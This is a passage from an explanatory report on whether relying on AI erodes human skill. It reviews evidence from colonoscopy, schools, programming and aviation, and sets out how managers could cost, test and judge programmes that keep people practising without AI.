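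Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data from people, but they describe how to do it. Researchers would record what share of tasks people delegate and occasionally give them a task to do without AI. From these records they could estimate the boundary and see whether people on either side of it diverge. Caosun and Aral propose randomly assigning different amounts or ways of using AI within a firm, then testing unaided performance every six months.

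A trial that measured only output would have to run for years to detect the loss of skill. In the example where the manager decides, output stays above its old level for four and a half years. Testing workers without AI could detect the loss much sooner. After one year, output would be about 12.5 per cent above its old level, but the worker's skill would be about 7 per cent lower.

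## Trials and clinical records of human skill after AI use

Researchers have tested how doctors, school students, programmers and online volunteers perform unaided after using AI. A low score can mean that people have lost a skill, as an experienced doctor may, or that they never acquired it, as may happen when a student copies a chatbot's answers. The clinical records mostly concern skills people already had, while most of the trials concern skills people were still learning.

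### Doctors who already had the skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in about the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

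| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients examined without the tool and 25.3 per cent of those examined with it. Both rates were lower than the doctors' rate before they had the tool, but someone who saw only the later figures would conclude that AI had raised detection. As in Heydari's invented example, AI can seem more useful because unaided performance has fallen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has led some randomized trials to overstate the benefit of AI.

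A change in the patients could also explain the figures. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would be lower both with and without AI. It was lower in both cases, although the difference with AI was small enough to be chance. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but included more men, who are more likely to have them. Adjusting for age and sex left the fall almost unchanged. However, the reason for the examination was unknown in 37 per cent of the unaided cases, so the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.

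Detection fell most, by 8 and 12 points, at the two centres that had started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression to the mean could explain why these two centres fell further than the others, but it could explain the overall fall only if the group as a whole had an unusually good autumn.

Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the drop looks too fast to be a gradual loss of skill. The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and their detection rate fell by a fifth within about three months. In Caosun and Aral's example, a worker who delegated half of all tasks would lose less than 4 per cent of skill in that time. Attention can decline much faster, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the tool become less motivated and less focused when they work without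 it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any extra misses were probably among the less dangerous growths.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Polish study is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

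| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' detection rate was nearly eight points lower without AI than with it, while the experienced doctors' rate showed no measurable difference. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for who did each examination, because those with high detection rates did more of the later examinations. The less experienced doctors also gained 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

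The result for the experienced doctors is more informative. The uncertainty range for their true rate after AI is roughly 23 to 31 per cent, so a lasting drop of six points, the size of the drop in Poland, falls just outside it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

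Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre for three years, with a detection tool in half of its examination rooms. Doctors' detection improved when they used the tool and did not decline when they worked without it. Those who started with a high detection rate also improved without it. Responding to two critics in *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers suggest that these doctors may have learned from the tool, but three years of ordinary practice could have had the same effect. Doctors also found 31 invasive cancers without the tool and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. These cancers were too large for the tool to make much difference, so the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed.

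The Japanese doctors also kept practising without AI, because only some of the rooms they worked in had it. Their record is therefore encouraging for people who mix aided and unaided work, but it can't show what happens to doctors who always use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one clinical study, the Polish one.

### Two kinds of chatbot in a Turkish school

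*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

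The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with a plain chatbot, with a tutor that gave hints but not answers, or with only their books and notes. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. These are the average scores out of 100, after adjustment for differences such as earlier grades:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
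| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with only books and notes scored a third lower in practice than those who used the plain chatbot, but a fifth higher in the exam, so working without AI produced a worse-before-better pattern within a single session. Students who used the AI tutor did much better in practice than both other groups, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, which shows that protecting a skill doesn't have to lower performance at the time.

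The tutor did so well partly because it was more accurate. Its instructions included a correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, whereas the plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, so the tutor's lead would probably be smaller. Bastani and colleagues estimated that, on problems the plain chatbot always got right, it raised practice scores by 36 points and the tutor raised them by 34. On those problems, students given hints did about as well in practice as students given answers.

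The plain chatbot lowered scores by about 3.5 points on exam problems that matched those practice problems, and by 5.4 points overall. The smaller figure could be due to chance, but it suggests that the chatbot's wrong answers were not the main cause of the harm. Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?"

The tutor required extra work from teachers, who had to prepare material for every practice problem. It more than doubled students' practice scores but didn't help them learn more than their books and notes did. Students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school that relied on practice scores or students' opinions would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the plain chatbot.

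### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The people who had used AI averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others averaged about 65 per cent. (Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67 per cent in its summary, but the gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is only about 15 percentage points.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. While programming, the typical person without AI had run into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, compared with one error for the typical AI user.

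People without AI took about 25 minutes on average and those with it about 23, a difference that could be chance. But four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second program in time, while everyone with AI finished. In an earlier pilot study with 20 people, 60 per cent of those without AI finished, compared with 90 per cent of those with it. Several had struggled with general features of the Python programming language that had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints on those features for the main trial, in which 85 per cent of people without AI finished. Some of the early drop in performance during practice may therefore come from obstacles unrelated to the skill, which a manager could remove without doing the learning for people.

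Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by what they had asked for:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
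| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked AI only about concepts scored as well on the quiz as those without AI and took no longer. Those who delegated everything saved five or six minutes but scored about 26 points lower. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use AI. A more capable programmer may both ask better questions and score higher.

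Working slowly was not a sign of learning. The people who relied on AI to fix their errors took the longest and scored the lowest on the quiz. Those who retyped the AI's code took longer than those who pasted it, but scored no better.

### People who gave up sooner

AI may also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults. In two, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The third experiment used the same design with reading questions.

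People with AI solved more of the early fraction problems and skipped fewer, so working without it had an immediate cost. On the final problems, which nobody had AI for, the result was reversed:

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no earlier AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
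| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second fraction experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group than in the group without AI. In the second, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

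In that experiment, 61 per cent of people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints or explanations and 77 per cent for people who worked without AI. The groups did about equally well at the start, but they may have differed in how much they cared about the task.

Adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so the people who had used AI may instead have not warmed up on the earlier problems, or been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. Unaided work then feels harder, so people delegate more, which makes unaided work feel harder still. This would be a reinforcing loop, but the experiments were too short to test it.

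Cheating could also distort online experiments like these. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. If some volunteers without the sidebar had secretly used another chatbot throughout, they would still have had it for the final problems, when the others lost theirs.

### Trials that found no loss or a gain

Several trials have found that people did as well or better unaided after using AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one at the University of Nottingham, where 572 students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then practised for about 20 minutes. Some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. In a test without AI, they scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had practised with only a web browser, which places their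 average student above about four fifths of the browser group. Students who had ChatGPT without the advice scored about the same as the browser group.

This is stronger evidence about ways of using AI than the programmers' screen recordings, because the researchers randomly chose who got the advice. But the students only had to learn, and a worker who has a deadline to meet may ignore the same advice.

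The same paper describes a ten-session trial with 69 beginners in programming, aged 10 to 17. Those who used Codex, an AI system that writes code, did far better during training. On a test without Codex immediately afterwards, they scored 61 per cent and the others 63 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A week later the Codex users did slightly better at modifying code, though the evidence is weak. The paper also reports a trial in which a group with ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than its comparison group on an unaided skills test in virtual reality. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that an experiment by Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they used it but did not change their later performance.

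In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final phase. The researchers link the worse performance to help that replaced people's own reasoning. People who found the puzzles hard may also have asked for more help, which could explain some of the difference.

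The results are mixed, so a general claim that AI damages skill is hard to defend. Losses appear mostly among people who could get complete answers on request, and gains mostly among those who had guidance or used AI to understand the material.

### How long the effects last

Most of these trials tested people within minutes of their using AI, so their results could reflect either a brief drop in effort or a lasting failure to learn. An exception is a randomized trial by Barcaui, which, according to Liu and colleagues, found a lasting loss of performance among undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework.

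Some records cover years but lack random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a commercial maths platform covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that students could easily hand to AI with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The results suggest that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them.

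*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested heavier use of AI generally improved more slowly. This did not hold for users who had made the rosters of two major contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper attributes the difference to the skill needed to qualify, which screens out people who let AI replace their practice. Studying only the contestants would therefore make AI use look harmless.

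No study has followed people long enough to see whether the benefits of keeping up a skill eventually outweigh the output lost to practicing it. The school trial comes closest, but the gain it found was a higher exam score in the same session, not better work later. A full test would have some employees regularly work without AI, measure how much less they produced, and continue until they needed the skill, for instance to catch the AI's mistakes or to keep working when it breaks down.

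The studies also provide little evidence for or against predictions of permanent loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors each did between 100 and 312 examinations with AI and then returned to roughly their old detection rate without it. Doctors who have used AI for every examination for ten years might not recover as easily, and none of these studies includes them.

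## Why a practice programme can look like a failure, and how to judge it

A practice programme is any rule, training or tool design that keeps people doing or learning tasks AI could do for them. Without long-term trials, managers have to judge these programmes on partial evidence, and most of the early evidence counts against them.

### Four units a day

Suppose a team makes 100 units a day with AI and 60 without it. Its manager has everyone work unaided one day in ten. The team loses 40 units on each of those days, or 4 units a day on average. In return, it can still make 60 units on a day when the AI is unavailable, instead of the 30 it would make without practice.

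If the AI is unavailable on a share p of days, average daily output is

with practice: 96(1 − p) + 60p

without practice: 100(1 − p) + 30p

The first is larger only when 34p is more than 4, so judged on output alone, the programme is worthwhile only if the AI is unavailable on more than about 12 per cent of days, or 29 days in a working year of 250. Few firms would keep a system that failed so often, and failures that frequent would give the team more unaided days than the programme does. At a more believable failure rate of 1 per cent, practice loses the team about 990 units of output a year and saves it 75.

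The practising team's output stays at about 96 for as long as the programme lasts, whereas servicing a machine eventually raises output above its old level. The programme is like fire insurance. A household that pays premiums for 20 years without a fire ends up poorer than its uninsured neighbour, but it wasn't wrong to insure.

Practice may also protect output on ordinary days. Suppose people who never work unaided gradually give the AI poorer instructions and overlook more of its mistakes, so their output with AI falls from 100 to 94. The practising team, at 96, is now ahead, but a manager who compares it only with its own past output of 100 will see a permanent loss.

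The example assumes that one day in ten is enough to keep the skill, which may be optimistic. If skill settles at a level proportional to the amount of unaided work, as Caosun and Aral assume, the team would end up making only 6 units unaided. Practice days would then reduce average output by more than 9 units a day while preserving almost no skill.

### When errors are expensive

The calculation changes if skilled people also catch serious mistakes. Suppose ten serious errors get into the team's work every 100 days, with or without AI. A team that has kept its skill catches eight of them, and one that hasn't catches four. Over 100 days, the programme reduces output by 400 units, and four fewer errors go uncaught. It is therefore worthwhile if an uncaught error loses the team more than 100 units, or one day's output, even if the AI never breaks down. If people make one extra uncaught error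 during their ten unaided days, the net reduction is only three errors, and each would have to lose the team more than 133 units.

The same programme can be wasteful in a department where a mistake means a misworded email and worthwhile in one where it means a missed tumour.

A programme's value is harder to judge when it prevents rare disasters. The programme costs 1,000 units a year. Suppose it prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a one in 20 chance of happening each year and would cost 40,000 units. The expected saving is 2,000 units a year, twice the programme's cost. Yet a firm without the programme has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without the disaster. If it did, its accounts would look better than those of a firm that had paid for the programme, and the practice would seem wasted.

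### A cost that managers see and a benefit they don't

Managers count lost output the same day, but they seldom measure what people can do without AI. In medicine, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) note in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that researchers eagerly benchmark AI systems but rarely benchmark doctors who have passed their specialist exams. One exception is the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. In the MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, which Heydari describes, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do and the cancer detection rate was similar. Those results don't show whether years of working this way would change what radiologists can do alone.

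People's opinion of their own skill is a poor substitute for a test. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

The benefit of practice is often an error or breakdown that didn't happen, and as the engineer at the car company observed, nobody gets credit for that. The benefit of AI is easier to see. Anderson, in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, describes a consultant and self-confessed poor programmer who used it to produce 7,000 lines of code in five minutes. But code produced this way may contain "technical debt", shortcuts that make later work harder and that nobody notices at the time. On long projects, according to Anderson's interviews and simulations, this debt can wipe out much of the early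 gain.

Practice also produces visible mistakes. Someone who works without the AI one day in ten will make some errors that it would have prevented, and those errors go on record. A colleague who always delegates to the AI has a cleaner record but may be less able to cope when it fails.

### Competitors who delegate everything

The practising team makes 96 units while a rival that delegates everything to the AI makes 100 for the same wages. The practising firm has to charge about 4 per cent more or accept a lower profit. It may lose customers before the AI fails, even if its managers understand what the practice is for.

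In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without AI systems seizing power. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, and organizations would replace people one role at a time. On this view, a practice programme puts an organization at a disadvantage, so competition tends to eliminate such programmes.

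*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, questions whether competition is that strong, because governments can regulate companies and people who hold wealth or office have good reason to keep control. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it appears, and that refusing to hand decisions to an AI that reliably serves people's interests could be a grave mistake.

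The point about time is weaker than it sounds when applied to skill. In the example, the rival's output stays at 100 while its unaided output falls by half, so its managers would not know they had a problem without a test. Retraining also takes time, which they may not have if they discover the loss during a breakdown.

Regulation is the more convincing part of the reply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) similarly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for counting only feedback that makes matters worse. In system dynamics terms, their account has reinforcing loops but no balancing ones, such as opposition from workers, voters or professional bodies. Regulation provides a balancing loop in aviation. According to Ong and colleagues, the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, so no European airline can undercut another by skipping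 that training. But aviation took decades of accident investigations and persistent lobbying to reach its present approach, and although Jedlička gives reasons to expect opposition to AI, they don't show that it would come in time.

### How pilots keep up manual flying

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends that US airlines encourage more hand flying. It says pilots should, at least periodically, fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when, based on the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience.

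The guidance isn't mandatory, and the FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports the number. Ong and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that hospitals consider quotas for unaided work. Quotas are easy to check, but nobody has established the right number for either job.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). It encourages manual flying "when feasible" but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board, and to track how often and how far flights deviate from normal precision. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

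Simulator studies support the regulators' concern, although their findings differ on which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows a pilot how to steer) switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well with both aids off, and left their course on only one of 48 arrival assignments.

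The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Most could operate the beacon equipment, but four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off.

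Pilots who said they sometimes practised diagnosing puzzling instrument readings did no better with these failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few familiar faults. If so, an airline could run a practice programme faithfully and still fail to protect the skill it needs. The researchers recommend practising these mental skills more often, perhaps on ordinary computers, which would take no flying time.

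They also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that following the automation closely helps maintain a skill, although inattentive pilots may also do worse for other reasons. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so they could measure the pilots' current skill but not how much they had lost.

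*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about pilots' handling skills. In a manual approach flown by 126 randomly selected airline pilots, those from long-haul fleets, who make fewer flights, were less precise than those from short-haul fleets. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies can both be right, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as more than 300 feet of altitude, and pilots can lose some precision before they make an error that large.

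*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a more recent simulator study, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. It suggests that knowledge of how the automatic systems work together fades more readily than other knowledge. Time away was not the only cause. The groups were small, so the findings are tentative, but they suggest that people need practice with automation as well as without it.

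None of these studies tests whether more hand-flying prevents accidents, though pilots widely believe in it. RASG-PA (2024), an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports a survey with 5,650 responses, which found overall that manual skills can be lost without regular practice. But many pilots are still reluctant or unable to practise.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) points to one reason: airlines record flight data, and pilots who fly by hand are afraid of showing up in it as "the bad guys". Less experienced pilots practise least. In the survey of just over 20 airlines, 30 per cent admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly manually. Airlines need the data that EASA asks for, but treating every deviation during practice as a fault will discourage practice.

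### Hospitals, schools and firms

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are also adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. At Banner Health, an American hospital group, staff examine every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Such a review may keep out a harmful tool, but the hospital would have to test trainees working without AI to know whether it had protected their skill.

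Ong and colleagues, who include flight safety staff from Lufthansa, go further and propose that doctors do a minimum amount of work without AI, with their results on those cases serving as a baseline for detecting decline. Trainees might not get AI tools until they had reached basic competence. Hospitals would also stage "surprise breaks" from AI to see whether staff could work safely without it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* likewise recommends that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and have it assessed periodically.

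A day without AI in a hospital could harm a patient whose illness the AI would have caught. Doctors can instead practise with the AI still on. A radiologist can read a scan alone and record a conclusion before looking at the AI's. This takes extra time, but the patient still gets both readings.

The output lost to practice also depends on when the team practises. If the invented team works unaided only on slow days, when customers want 70 units, it loses 10 units each time instead of 40. The average loss falls from 4 units a day to 1, and the programme increases total output if the AI is unavailable on more than about 3 per cent of days. The FAA similarly suggests practising when the workload is low. However, people then practise under easy conditions and may need the skill under hard ones.

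Schools can notice a loss more easily than most employers because they already test students without AI in supervised exams. They also may not have to accept lower performance in the meantime, as the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial showed.

Most firms have no equivalent of a school exam or a pilot's simulator check. Anderson advises organizations with less experienced workers to rely on AI less, because it helps those workers most at first but they are least able to recognize technical debt. He also warns that people who specialize quickly with AI's help can lose track of what their colleagues know. Testing people one at a time would miss this, so a firm should sometimes have a whole team do a job together without AI.

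### When patience becomes an excuse

A programme's defenders could use these arguments together to excuse almost any failure. If a good programme lowers output, shows no savings and makes competitors look better, they can say they expected every disappointing result. Firms that have adopted AI can say the same about their early losses.

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students decided how much more research money to give a division of an imaginary company after learning how it had done. Some had chosen the division for the first round of funding themselves, and others had taken over someone else's choice. Students gave the most when they had made the first choice themselves and the division had done badly. The money already spent was the same for both groups, so the sunk-cost fallacy alone can't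 explain the difference. People seemed to be defending their own decision.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw tested ways to reduce this tendency. Two that helped were setting in advance a minimum result below which people would change course, and telling people that others would judge how they made the decision rather than its outcome. Students with imaginary budgets have less at stake than managers, whose jobs may depend on a programme, so these remedies might work less well in a firm. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to let the person who started a programme decide alone whether it continues.

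Stopping too early is also a mistake, and the one Repenning and Sterman saw most often. A stopping rule should therefore allow just enough time for the effect the programme's defenders predict to appear.

### Tests that separate a dip from a failure

Before the programme starts, its defenders should write down how much output they expect to lose, for how long, whether they expect it to recover, and what the programme will achieve. If they predict a worse-before-better course and output never rises again, the programme has failed by their own standard. If they start calling it insurance only then, they are probably escalating. The managers at the Lima refinery had seen an early loss in the game before they met one in the plant, but a written figure is harder to reinterpret.

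The second requirement is a direct test of unaided performance, and the third is a comparison group that delegates as usual. The table shows why a manager needs both. It gives four possible results for the invented team after a few years, assuming the AI has been available throughout.

| What has happened | Average output, practising team | Average output, comparison team | Unaided output, practising team | Unaided output, comparison team |
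|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice has kept the skill | 96 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Practice has kept the skill and protected output with AI | 96 | 94 | 60 | 30 |
| One day in ten was too little | 93 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| The skill would have lasted anyway | 96 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Ordinary output is the same in the first and last rows, although the programme is useful insurance in one and pointless in the other. Testing only the practising team wouldn't help, because it scores 60 in both rows. Heydari explains that taking the AI away shows what people can do now, but not what they could have done if they had worked differently. To find that out, some teams have to work each way over time, and it is best to draw lots to decide which teams practise.

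The groups can be small. If people who delegate everything lose half their skill in 2.3 years, as in Caosun and Aral's illustration, they will be about 14 per cent worse unaided after six months and 26 per cent worse after a year. If individual scores have a standard deviation of a quarter of the average, a firm would need about 50 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the loss at six months. At one year it would need only about 16, whereas a comparison of disasters avoided could take decades.

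A poor test can make a practice programme look better or worse than it is. The FAA warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids. People also need a reason to try hard on the test. Frequent tests would give the comparison group practice, which would hide the skill lost without it.

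A firm can also measure how well people catch errors without waiting for real ones. It can plant known AI mistakes in both groups' work, compare how many each group catches, and remove any that go uncaught before delivering the work. If the practising team catches eight in ten and the other team four in ten, the difference will show within weeks.

Finally, the programme needs a stopping date and a threshold for continuing past it. For instance, the manager might agree to end or redesign it after 18 months unless the practising team makes at least 10 more units unaided than the comparison team. That rule would apply if the practice isn't working, or if the skill lasts without it.

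These tests can't show how often the AI will fail or how much a disaster would cost. Defenders of a programme can always justify it by imagining a worse disaster, so they should also write down their estimates of both and revise them as the firm records real outages and near misses. If the AI proves far more reliable than they assumed, that counts against the programme even if it has kept everyone's skill intact.

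### Skills that people can let go

Some skills aren't worth the effort of keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying when younger surgeons began to train in keyhole and robotic surgery. He feared they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

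His example is one surgeon's account, and it covers "many" complications, not all of them. It also depends on hindsight. In the years before the technology improved, some patients presumably still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way, and nobody could have known for how long. A hospital that dropped the skill at the start would have been taking a risk, even if it turned out well.

In the same article, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills doctors need to retain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) offers some help, though it is about assigning tasks rather than preserving skill. It distinguishes tasks by how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result and how easily someone can check it. A firm can let people forget how to do low-stakes, reversible, easily checked work, such as formatting a report. It has much more reason to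 keep a skill that people need for checking the AI, or one that would take longer to relearn than the firm could manage without it.

An organization may be right to keep only part of a skill. The 747 pilots had little need to navigate by radio beacon in ordinary work, and an airline might reasonably let them forget how to tune one. But most of them lacked the habit of working out where the aircraft was and what should happen next, and they would also need that habit to notice that the flight computer was wrong.
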